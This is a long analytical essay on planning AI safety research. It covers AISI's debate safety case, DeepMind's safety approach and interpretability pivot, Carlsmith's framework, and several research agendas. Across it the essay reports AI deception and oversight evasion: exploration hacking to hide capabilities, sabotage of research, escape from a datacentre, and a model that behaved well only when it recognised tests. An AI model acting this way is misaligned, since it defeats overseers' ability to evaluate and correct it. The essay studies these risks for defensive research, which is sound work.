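The planners then tried backcasting, which means imagining a success and asking what must have led to it. One version is to write many different stories in which AI goes well, such as a world with a global pause and one where a single developer answers to strong democratic institutions, and look for conditions that they share. Another is to divide the route into milestones. BlueDot Impact used five:

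1. Someone finds out how to control very powerful AI.
2. Developers deploy only systems that they can control.
3. The people who have those systems don't use them to dominate everyone else.
4. Most people keep some real power as machines take over their work.
5. People live in abundance and use AI to solve the world's remaining problems.

The milestones gave clearer direction than the list of risks, and different groups could take responsibility for different ones. However, the milestones had no fixed order. A struggle for power might break out while developers were still trying to coordinate, or later because of economic disruption. The measures that helped with several milestones were also general, such as buying time and building relationships with politicians, and a planner might have listed most of them without the exercise. This is one organisation's account of its own attempt, but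 it suggests that a comprehensive plan is hard to write.

### From a safety case to a research problem

UK AISI's alignment team works backward from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Tests can show that today's models lack the abilities needed for some of the worst outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control, but more capable models will need a different argument. *Safety cases at AISI* therefore proposed sketching safety cases for models more advanced than any that exist. A sketch is an argument that a developer might one day make, with some of the evidence still missing.

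The team writes a sketch, finds the claims that nothing yet supports, turns each gap into a well-defined problem in an established field, and pays researchers from that field to solve it. It chose honesty as its first goal because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to keep it safe. People could also ask an honest system whether a proposed action would do harm, and honesty is easier to define precisely than most other aspects of alignment.

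*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research and worries that the agent might sabotage the research by producing false results. The agent runs in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, does one or two weeks' worth of human work and sends back a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a model that imitates a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty becomes the best way to win, even on questions that a person couldn't answer alone.

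The argument forms a tree whose top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes. Four claims support it: the agent has learned to debate well, good debating leads to mostly correct answers, the agent will stay mostly correct in use, and its remaining errors will be too few to do serious damage. Further claims support these four, and every branch is supposed to end in evidence.

The first of the four, that the agent debates well, leads to one of the largest gaps. The company must show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, a point at which neither debater could do much better by following a different policy. It can tell that training has settled when the scores stop rising, but it must also show that the agent hasn't settled on a worse policy than it could have found. Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids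 trying a strategy that training would reward. For example, a debater might be capable of a winning kind of counterargument but never use it, to hide this from people. The scores would still level off, and the company would conclude that training had finished.

To rule this out, the company needs an "exploration guarantee", which is evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to get a robust one, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap. They say their reason for treating exploration hacking as the main danger is "mostly a hunch", and they left the evidence box for that claim empty.

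But the gap can now be stated as a question that has a clear meaning and suggests experiments: could this model earn substantially more reward than it does? That is a much better research question than whether the model is secretly scheming, which is where most people would start and which is hard to define, let alone answer. Researchers could freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, this is some evidence that it wasn't hacking its exploration. They could also train a model to hack its exploration deliberately and see which methods catch it. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when training finds a good solution, already covers part of the problem, but its standard results assume a convex problem, in which any low point is the lowest. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the team hopes to interest specialists in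 singular learning theory, which it considers closer to how neural networks behave.

The team says most of its open questions can be studied separately, without understanding the whole debate argument. It estimates that existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

### What the team and the fund have produced

Another gap has narrowed. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater could use an obfuscated argument, one with a flaw that neither side can find in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, only one of which is false. Bob knows something is wrong but can't tell which subclaim to attack.

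Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to offer an answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In their version, Bob only has to give each subclaim a probability, and he does well if Alice can't tell his estimates from better ones. He could give all 100 subclaims a probability of 99%. That estimate is badly wrong for the one false subclaim, but Alice can't tell which one it is either.

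The drawback of this answer is that the protocol can't resolve unstable questions. If Alice's conclusion depends on all 100 subclaims, for example, tiny differences in the estimates can reverse it, so the protocol gives no answer. That is safe but not very useful. Buhl and colleagues therefore also need to claim that small changes in the inputs usually won't change the result, and they supply no evidence for this claim either. They have replaced a problem that seemed fatal with one that might be manageable, which is probably the kind of progress to expect at this stage. They still say that the whole argument is "not strong with current techniques".

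For the recruitment step, AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, in July 2025 with over £15 million. This was a lot of money for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

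UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first funding round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans, including their explanation of how the work would make a difference, before choosing 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI's published terms tied monthly payments to milestone reports.

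The winners include people an ordinary alignment job advert might not have reached. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method intended to make it easier to predict which solution a model will settle on. Their project seems relevant to the claim about where training ends up, although AISI does not present it that way. A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is developing its own approach to trustworthy AI.

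Published results are only starting to appear. The fund helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a September paper on shaping a model's behaviour between its general training and its final fine-tuning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), from the same month, received support from the Australian government department that backs the fund. It cites a new paper by Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh on mechanism design for alignment, so the procedure has drawn at least some outside experts into writing about alignment. It is too early to tell whether they will close any of the gaps, since AISI announced the grants only seven months earlier.

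The next round of funding is also in doubt, and funding is part of why a list of well-defined problems attracts outsiders. In February AISI said applications would open in the summer. By August it thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### When the end state is wrong

If researchers plan backward from the wrong goal, they can derive every step correctly and still solve problems that don't matter. AISI's sketch shows how this could happen. Buhl and colleagues use "honest" to mean that the agent gives correct answers, but a research paper can mislead people without containing a false statement. Their argument also covers only low-stakes uses, where it takes many bad actions to cause serious harm, and they doubt that this will be true of the most dangerous superhuman systems.

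They reply that a low-stakes system could still be valuable if it did the research needed to make later systems safe. The team also expects some of the work to be useful even if debate fails. One commenter on its agenda didn't expect debate to work but was glad it led to subproblems worth solving anyway. Exploration guarantees, for instance, would help with almost any method that rewards a model for good behaviour. This is a good reply for problems near the bottom of the tree, which many possible goals share, but it is weaker for problems specific to one debate protocol. A cautious funder might therefore put more money into the shared problems.

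### Branches that nobody drew

The labelled gaps in a tree cover only the unknowns its makers recognised. The tree leaves out any branch they never thought of, and readers may believe it is complete because the diagram is neat.

Buhl and colleagues try to guard against this. Whenever they divide a claim into parts, they aim to explain why the parts are enough to establish it, unless that follows logically. For example, they divide the harm that the agent could do into sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the datacentre, and would ask outside experts to check that nothing is missing. They also list "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for completeness is ultimately that capable people looked for gaps and found none.

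*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly. Established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The paper argues that work on alignment too often uses them to justify a finished system. AISI's sketches partly escape this criticism because they come long before the system is built. Still, a team that starts with the claim it wants to defend may search less thoroughly for hazards than one that starts by looking for them.

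The choice of branches also reflects the earlier work of the people who drew the tree. Irving, AISI's chief scientist and a co-author of the sketch, helped propose debate as a safety method in 2018, so the team didn't arrive at debate purely by working backward from the goal. AISI acknowledges a similar bias in the fund's list of research areas. It says many of the alignment questions concern debate and related methods because its teams and collaborators had worked on those, and it invites proposals on other subjects.

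Publishing the tree lets outsiders look for what is missing. The commenter who doubted debate also pointed out a missing category, the study of how to develop vague concepts safely when they are too large to formalise first. He gave systematic human error as an example. In reply, a member of the team described a way to assume less about human judges, by supposing that they are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions and having the protocol report uncertainty whenever those errors could change the answer. He added that drawing the tree had made him think exploration hacking was a larger part of the alignment problem than he had believed.

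### Too many people following one plan

If everyone follows the same plan, any mistake in it affects everyone's work. An unfashionable idea that turns out to be right might never get funding because it doesn't fit the plan. A sequential plan increases the risk, since one false assumption near the top of the plan can waste all the work below it.

Supporters of a central plan reply that it can include resources for alternatives. If the wisest course is to try many unrelated ideas for two years, that should be the plan, and people can then try them more systematically. Convergence Analysis similarly allows for a portfolio of theories of victory. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with other kinds of evidence, such as tests of a model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, so that a flaw in one argument needn't invalidate the whole case.

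These replies work only if somebody protects the alternatives when money is short, and the people who write a plan are badly placed to judge the ideas they left out. A single official plan seems unlikely for now, because people in the field don't agree on an endgame. But a large funder could have much the same effect, since researchers tend to propose what they think it will fund. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* offers some protection, because the institute says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. Its fund therefore helps offset other funders' choices, as long as they don't start copying its list.

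## Working forward from current models and results

People who disagree about the end state can often agree on a useful next step. A group that works forward takes whichever step seems likely to reduce risk the most, then chooses again after seeing the result.

The best argument for working this way is that long chains of reasoning about unfamiliar systems usually contain a mistake. If a group derives a research problem from its final goal in five steps and has an 80% chance of getting each one right, the chance that all five are right is about 33%. A group that tests a defence on an existing model may learn within weeks whether it works there. It still has to assume that the result will hold for later models, but it can check this each time a new one is released.

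Postponing a problem can also make it easier to solve, because engineers can design a better defence against a dangerous ability once they know how models acquire it. Stein-Perlman points out that a strategist who concentrates on AI in 2030 may be deferring work on 2040 rather than neglecting it. If powerful AI arrives early, a group that has improved its defences step by step at least has its latest ones to use, while a half-finished derivation provides no protection.

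Stein-Perlman describes two aids to this kind of planning. One is nearcasting, Holden Karnofsky's term for asking what people should do if transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. The other is listing everything a company or government could do and looking for good options it has overlooked. Stein-Perlman sees such lists as a complement to reasoning back from goals, and thinks it can help to start with what an actor is unusually able to do.

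### Improving the odds at the margin

In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith names the outcomes he wants. The best is to keep control of AI and gain the main benefits of superintelligence. The second best is to keep control by giving up some of those benefits. He asks how people could improve their chances from where they are, rather than deriving a research programme from either outcome.

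He divides the challenge in two. The problem profile consists of technical facts that nobody controls, such as which kinds of training produce models that scheme against their developers. The competence profile is the range of problem profiles that civilisation would cope with. To get the total chance of avoiding failure, one multiplies the chance of facing each problem profile by the chance of coping with it, and adds up the results. Here is the sum for three profiles, with invented numbers:

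| Problem profile | Chance of facing it | Chance of coping with it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The total is 0.59. A project that raised the chance of coping with the medium problem by 0.1 would add 0.04 to the total. The same improvement on the hard problem would add only 0.02 and would probably require more resources. The chances add here because only one of the profiles is real, whereas in the weakest-link argument they multiplied because safety depended on every link. The worst case therefore doesn't automatically deserve the most attention.

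Carlsmith therefore warns against trying to guarantee safety however hard the problem is. Someone who insists on provably safe AI may neglect ordinary methods that would help a good deal. Someone who plans for a breakthrough that turns every old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence may end up supporting a very coercive world government. But he finds the hard case "disturbingly plausible" and doesn't want people to dismiss it. If its probability were 0.6 rather than 0.2, the same improvement of 0.1 would add 0.06, and work on it might be the best choice.

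In his model, each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Civilisation's competence depends on three "security factors". *Safety progress* extends the range, for example through better control of an AI system's motives. *Risk evaluation* tracks where the range and the frontier are and forecasts where the next step would put them. *Capability restraint* holds the frontier back when it would otherwise leave the range, whether through one company's caution, an agreement between rivals or a law.

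Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak torch, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. An explorer who lacks any one of these is in trouble. The invented sabotage team from earlier works mostly on risk evaluation. A better monitor wouldn't help if the company kept selling the coding agent after the team's monitor caught it planting security flaws.

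Competition between AI developers may push even the careful ones to take risks. Carlsmith therefore counts shared research, common tests and enforced rules as part of competence, along with how well a society's institutions and public debate work.

Carlsmith suggests that plans aim for "waystations", milestones short of the final goal. He understands the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to want a global pause first and then enhanced human researchers, perhaps through digital emulation of human brains. OpenAI's former superalignment team, much like Bowman, aimed for an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, a milestone that also especially interests Carlsmith. His list also includes a way to verify mathematically that a system is safe, and a coalition of safety-minded countries.

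He says a good waystation makes it clear why the rest of the journey becomes much easier. This requires some backward planning, since a planner has to know roughly where the journey leads. But it requires much less than a full theory of victory, and people with different final goals can share a waystation. The framework's main weakness is that it gives no estimates, so a funder can use it to ask whether the next million pounds should go to the lamp, the torch or the ability to stand still, but needs other sources to answer that question.

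### The assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has published the assumptions on which it works forward. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out five:

1. Developers will keep building the most advanced AI in the current way, using learning and search with growing amounts of computing power and data.
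2. AI capabilities will not stop at the human level, so people will need AI's help to supervise the strongest systems.
3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible. Safety measures should therefore be "anytime", meaning that a developer could put them in place quickly if it had to.
4. AI systems that automate research could speed up their own improvement, leaving people little time to react.
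5. Progress will be approximately continuous. If computing power and research effort grow gradually, general capabilities will not suddenly leap far ahead.

The fifth assumption matters most for working forward. If it holds, Shah and colleagues can test their methods on each generation of models and discover mistaken assumptions before they become disastrous. The assumption also lets them defer the new dangers that superintelligence might bring while they plan for AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

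They also defer addressing goal drift, in which a system learns so much while running that its goals change. One reason they gave was that AI systems were poor at picking up new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI as evidence, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. The best models have since nearly solved the original version, which weakens this reason for waiting, though it doesn't show that a model's goals will drift. Outsiders can notice this because Shah and colleagues wrote the reason down.

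Continuity means that capabilities improve gradually as inputs increase, not necessarily as time passes, so the fourth assumption could still leave safety teams with too little time. Suppose that models take 12 months to reach the next level of capability and that a safety team takes six months to find and fix whatever goes wrong there. If AI research becomes four times faster, the next level arrives in three months, and the team falls behind unless its work becomes at least twice as fast. Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research at roughly similar rates at first, since both involve tasks such as writing experiment code. They say it is hard to predict whether this will last.

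They sort dangers into four areas according to what kind of defence each needs:

- In misuse, a person deliberately gets an AI system to do harm, such as attacking a power station's computers.
- In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developer didn't intend, such as giving an answer it knows to be wrong.
- In a mistake, it doesn't know that it is causing harm. A system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
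- Structural risks come from many people, organisations and AI systems acting together, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The approach covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering can deal with most mistakes, and that structural risks need new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily supply. They acknowledge that governance is at least as important as the technical work. Still, the plan omits structural risks partly because they were hard for this developer to address, which shows how planning from one's own abilities affects what a plan covers.

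The company relies on its frontier safety framework to guard against misuse. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model whose goals match its developer's, partly through methods such as debate. The second assumes that this has failed and treats the model as potentially hostile, limiting its access and monitoring it constantly. Developers could hand the next round of alignment work to AI only if the first line succeeds, because a misaligned model might deliberately do that work badly even if it is well contained.

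Shah and colleagues also consider what would happen if their first assumption were wrong. If progress within the current paradigm stalled, much of their research would matter less, but there would also be less danger. If a different way of building AI replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer apply and they would have to rethink their approach.

### A disappointing experiment

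Shah and colleagues hoped that interpretability would strengthen many of these defences, though they said it had not yet done so. One popular interpretability tool was the sparse autoencoder. A language model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a question mark or a dangerous chemical.

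Developers train an autoencoder to rebuild the original list as accurately as possible from as few features as possible. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale these tools to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The team judged new designs largely by how well they traded off accuracy against the number of features. But nobody knew a model's "true" features, so a better score didn't show that an autoencoder had found them.

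Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot has harmful intent. They compared them with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the list. They predicted that a probe using only a few readable features would ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so do better on unfamiliar requests.

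They ran the experiment on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model from Google. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 unfamiliar examples from other sources. The unfamiliar examples included harmful requests disguised in ways absent from the probes' training data, and harmless requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

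The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, where 1 means that it always ranks a harmful request above a harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples properly. Probes that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of the prediction. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

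Another test by Smith and colleagues helps explain why. They trained linear probes on the lists that the autoencoders had rebuilt and compared them with probes trained on the original lists. Performance was less than 0.003 lower on familiar data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar examples, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training. The autoencoders had lost information that mattered mainly in new situations.

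The experiment has weaknesses. The simple probe scored 0.999, so autoencoders could at best match it, and the task was much better suited to exposing their failures than to showing an advantage. The probe also benefited from the autoencoders. By looking at their features, the team noticed that only the harmless examples included questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe could have exploited this difference instead of detecting intent, so the team corrected the data for both methods. After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues were no longer sure that even a perfect autoencoder should have won.

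They said that these results alone would not have been enough to change course, but other researchers were finding much the same on other tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested autoencoders on many datasets. Autoencoders occasionally did best on a dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. The study isn't fully independent, as two of its five authors also worked on the DeepMind experiment. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare them with. However, Smith and colleagues cite work at Anthropic that found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting biological misuse.

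Together these results are good evidence that the field had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders, as Smith and colleagues suggested. But the results don't show that the tools are useless, and the team still recommends them for finding things nobody thought to look for, like the missing questions.

### What the team did next

Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. The team admits to "significant tactical errors" in its autoencoder research, which took up much of 2024, and thinks it would have progressed much faster by testing the tools on practical tasks from the start. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, has given up on more than one tool. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability, a deep and reliable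 understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead.

The team now starts each focused project with a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is a goal that would help make AGI go well, and the proxy task is something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. The team tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail.

Its main example is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The North Star here is to stop future models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current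 model. The best method derived its pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it. It is still hard to show that subtracting a pattern removes only the awareness and doesn't itself cause some of the bad behaviour.

By the following summer the changes had spread beyond interpretability. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, confirm that the team moved most of its effort away from autoencoders after "primarily negative results". The simple probes did better, and the team has helped to build them into the systems that protect Gemini, Google's main family of models, against misuse. This use of probes grew out of an experiment, without anyone having to derive it from an end state. Smith and colleagues had included the linear probe as a baseline, and its performance surprised them.

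DeepMind's safety researchers have also started working on aligning current Gemini models. They used to avoid this because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think that today's models probably resemble those that will greatly accelerate AI research, so progress on aligning today's models may transfer to the later ones. Choices made now may also influence how later models turn out. And if timelines are very short, near-future Gemini models may do the AI research themselves, which would make them the models that need to be aligned.

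Shah and Farquhar say the team found its written plans, including the 2025 approach, "very useful for organizing our work internally" and for keeping it aimed at the right goals. This is self-report from two people who helped write that approach, and they give no example of a decision that would have gone differently without it. The team's changes of direction don't provide an obvious example either. Experiments led the team away from autoencoders. In the case of Gemini, the 2025 approach already favoured methods that fit easily into current training, and its continuity assumption was already a reason to learn from current models. If the team was still avoiding Gemini's everyday alignment problems at that point, the plan was compatible with both avoiding them and working on them.

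### Reducing confusion first

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks this kind of iteration starts too early. In *The Plan* (2021), his first step is to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency", and his second is to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He thinks researchers don't yet know which questions to ask, which approximations work or what they can safely ignore. For example, they can't say whether a bacterium has goals, or how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another.

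Iteration works only if people can recognise an improvement, and Wentworth doubts that they can for alignment. He compares inventing measures of alignment and improving scores on them to extending the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon.

His own work begins with abstraction, or how a system represents high-level things such as trees without tracking every atom. He wants a "thermometer" that could measure such concepts in any system, including a neural network. He chose the subject because many other questions depend on it. The case for funding problems that several safety arguments share is similar. He still wants experiments, but to test a theory rather than to improve alignment directly.

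Wentworth gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, with a median estimate of 10 to 15 years until AGI. He would switch to assembling the best available solution only when about 18 to 24 months remained. This rule depends on someone noticing the deadline that far ahead, which would be difficult if progress accelerated as Shah and colleagues fear. He also expected that within about five years, or by around the end of 2026, the field would go from not knowing what to ask to having a general roadmap and tools. He published updates on the plan in December 2022 and December 2024, and a new version in December 2023.

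DeepMind's experience with autoencoders partly supports Wentworth. A skilled team spent much of a year improving a score without knowing what a better score meant, which is very close to his complaint about gliders. But the team corrected the mistake with a better measurement and didn't need a theory of agency first. This was possible because people can usually tell whether a request is harmful, and so can label examples. They can't yet do that for a superhuman system's plans, so Wentworth's argument is much stronger for such systems.

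### Does forward planning favour what is easy to measure?

Wentworth's doubt leads to a common objection, that people who plan forward will choose problems on which they can show progress and neglect more important ones. A measure can also become unreliable once people try hard to score well on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a broadly favorable review of DeepMind's new approach, identifies this as the risk present in every part of it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that a team can't pursue understanding and better scores at the same time, because the scores will take priority.

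One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

The interpretability team acknowledges the danger. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying in their reasoning could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. The team responds by repeatedly looking for flaws in its own proxy tasks and replacing any that no longer track the North Star. It also argues that understanding can be measured. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. For curiosity-driven work, the team allows a period of free exploration, ideally about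 two weeks, then looks for a task that would test whatever it has found and moves on if there isn't one.

This is a good reply to the claim that proxies must be shallow, and it would have saved the team months of work on autoencoders. It is less convincing about breakthroughs. Two weeks is not long to develop a new theory, and a rule that drops ideas without a test will drop some good ones. When the best available proxies are very poor, the team usually prefers to wait for more capable models. Waiting is reasonable if progress is continuous and slow enough to react to, but in the meantime the problems that are hardest to measure get the least work.

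Shah and Farquhar say that a project on alignment evaluations is usually either important or tractable, but not both. Automated audits of a model's behaviour are very tractable, but it is unclear whether they matter for the most serious risks. Tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool would be hugely important but seem very intractable. Their team has built some evaluations to get the easier gains, including one that uses real situations from deployment to see whether a model will sabotage its work. They guess that it might catch early, clumsy scheming models but probably wouldn't catch highly competent ones.

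However, the same team doesn't choose all its research by what it can measure. It has continued theoretical work on debate and proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world. Shah and colleagues also recommended investing in slower research such as agent foundations, the field of Wentworth's plan, even though it didn't fit their own "anytime" approach. A group that works forward can likewise set aside part of its budget for important problems that have no good proxy task, and judge that work by its arguments until someone finds a way to test it.

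## How research agendas are organised and whether they set priorities

A research team can decide how much of its budget to set aside for problems it can't yet measure. People who write an agenda for a whole field have less control because most of their readers work for someone else, so they can only choose which problems to list, how to group them and whether to call some more important than others. AISI's alignment team groups problems by their place in a safety case, and Google DeepMind groups dangers by the kind of defence they need. Four other agendas each use a different principle.

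### Four ways to sort the problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and five other researchers, sorts problems by type of technical failure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems:

- Negative side effects: a system damages something that nobody told it to protect.
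- Reward hacking: it finds a way to score well without doing the job.
- Scalable oversight: people can't check everything it does.
- Safe exploration: it has to learn without trying anything disastrous.
- Robustness to distributional shift: it meets situations unlike those in its training.

An engineer can work on any of these five problems without having an opinion about superintelligence, so sorting by type of failure gave people who disagreed about the distant future some problems in common. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless trace the problems to older philosophical worries. Side effects, for example, recall Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. Sorting by failure also left out harm from a system that works as designed, such as a chatbot that follows a criminal's instructions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not rank the five problems,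 which its authors chose themselves.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a conference in April 2025, sorts research by stage of defence. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, development covers how to build a trustworthy system, and control covers monitoring and intervention once the system exists. The idea is defence in depth, or using several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses.

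A committee of eight drafted the text from the *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen existing agendas, including those of AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference and gave feedback. The committee revised the draft over several rounds to keep the points of broad agreement. The committee left out policy research. The stages overlap somewhat. Song and colleagues note that a filter that blocks questions about bioweapons can fall into different areas, depending on whether one counts it as part of the system.

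The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sorts questions by how the world might respond to advanced AI. Its agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), lists about 400 questions and describes four scenarios:

- Off Switch and Halt: countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them. One question is which computing power governments would have to monitor after a halt.
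- US National Project: the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. Researchers would need to find out how to measure the American lead.
- Light-Touch: companies carry on with little government involvement, much as they did in 2025. Here the team asks how much governments should be able to see of private AI development.
- Threat of Sabotage: countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects. This works only if security is weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere, but strong enough to keep terrorists out, and the team asks whether it would be.

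The team drew partly on scenarios that other people had described, and it openly prefers the first, a halt. It rates a halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and medium-risk for locking in a bad regime. No other scenario gets more than one "low". These ratings are the team's own judgement, and they influence the rest of the agenda. Under each of the other three scenarios, some of the questions are about how to move to a safer one.

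Whether this is sensible depends on whether the scenarios are forecasts or options. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a halt and a 50% chance that governments keep a light touch. If the scenarios are forecasts, a question that matters only during a halt deserves a fifth of the weight of an equally useful question about the light-touch world. If they are options, research on how to enforce a halt could make one more likely, so the low starting probability is a weaker reason to neglect that research. MIRI's team mostly treats them as options. A funder who thinks a halt is impossible even with more research would have to reweight the list, and might start with the separate group of questions that the team considers useful in many scenarios, such as trends in the cost of running AI models.

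Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cover a narrower subject, where AI meets cybersecurity. It includes protecting models from theft and containing AI agents that may themselves be malicious. The paper is the only one of the four agendas that ranks topics by a scoring procedure:

1. Researchers from the security company Irregular and the think tank RAND invited 30 experts to scoping interviews and held five. From these they drew up a list of 60 possible projects.
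2. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society met at a workshop, where they added ideas, merged duplicates and scored each area for importance.
3. Seven more experts judged how difficult each area would be to carry out, and the researchers looked up how much work was already under way.
4. The researchers combined these results into a cost-effectiveness score and took the top ten areas by importance and the top ten by cost-effectiveness.

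The lists of the ten most important and ten most cost-effective areas cover 18 areas in all. The two on both lists are better sharing of information about incidents and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. Neither list's top area appears on the other. The most important is a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, and the most cost-effective is an open collection of trusted security tools and guidance. A funder who follows one list will therefore miss eight of the ten areas on the other.

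This happens because the second list takes effort into account. For example, if a project with an importance of 9 needs six units of effort and a project with an importance of 5 needs two, the first gives 1.5 points per unit and the second gives 2.5, so the less important project ranks higher. But that project may not be able to use much money, since a collection of guidance needs a limited number of editors. A funder can use a cost-effectiveness ranking to decide where to start, but the importance ranking is a better guide to where most of a large budget might end up.

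The exact order is probably not very reliable. If 14 experts score an area out of ten and their scores typically differ from the average by two points (an invented figure), the average has a standard error of about 0.5. Areas half a point apart could easily swap places with a different panel, and the area ranked eleventh might be as good as the one ranked tenth.

Gekker and colleagues also disclose conflicts of interest in detail. Irregular sells red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) and security assessments to AI companies and governments. Its staff helped design the method, and the results include standards for red-teaming and protocols for auditing AI companies. RAND's independent reviewers knew about this and had to consider whether the method favoured anyone with an interest. This was a serious precaution, but only a second panel with different organisers could show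 whether the ranking would have been the same.

| Agenda | Sorted by | Who chose the topics | Order of work | Resources and dependencies | When to drop a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Type of technical failure | Six authors | No ranking | Not stated | Not stated |
| Singapore Consensus (Song and colleagues) | Stage of defence | A committee, using earlier agendas and comments from over 100 participants | No ranking in 2025. The 2026 edition calls some priorities critical | No budgets. Risk assessment informs the later stages | Not stated |
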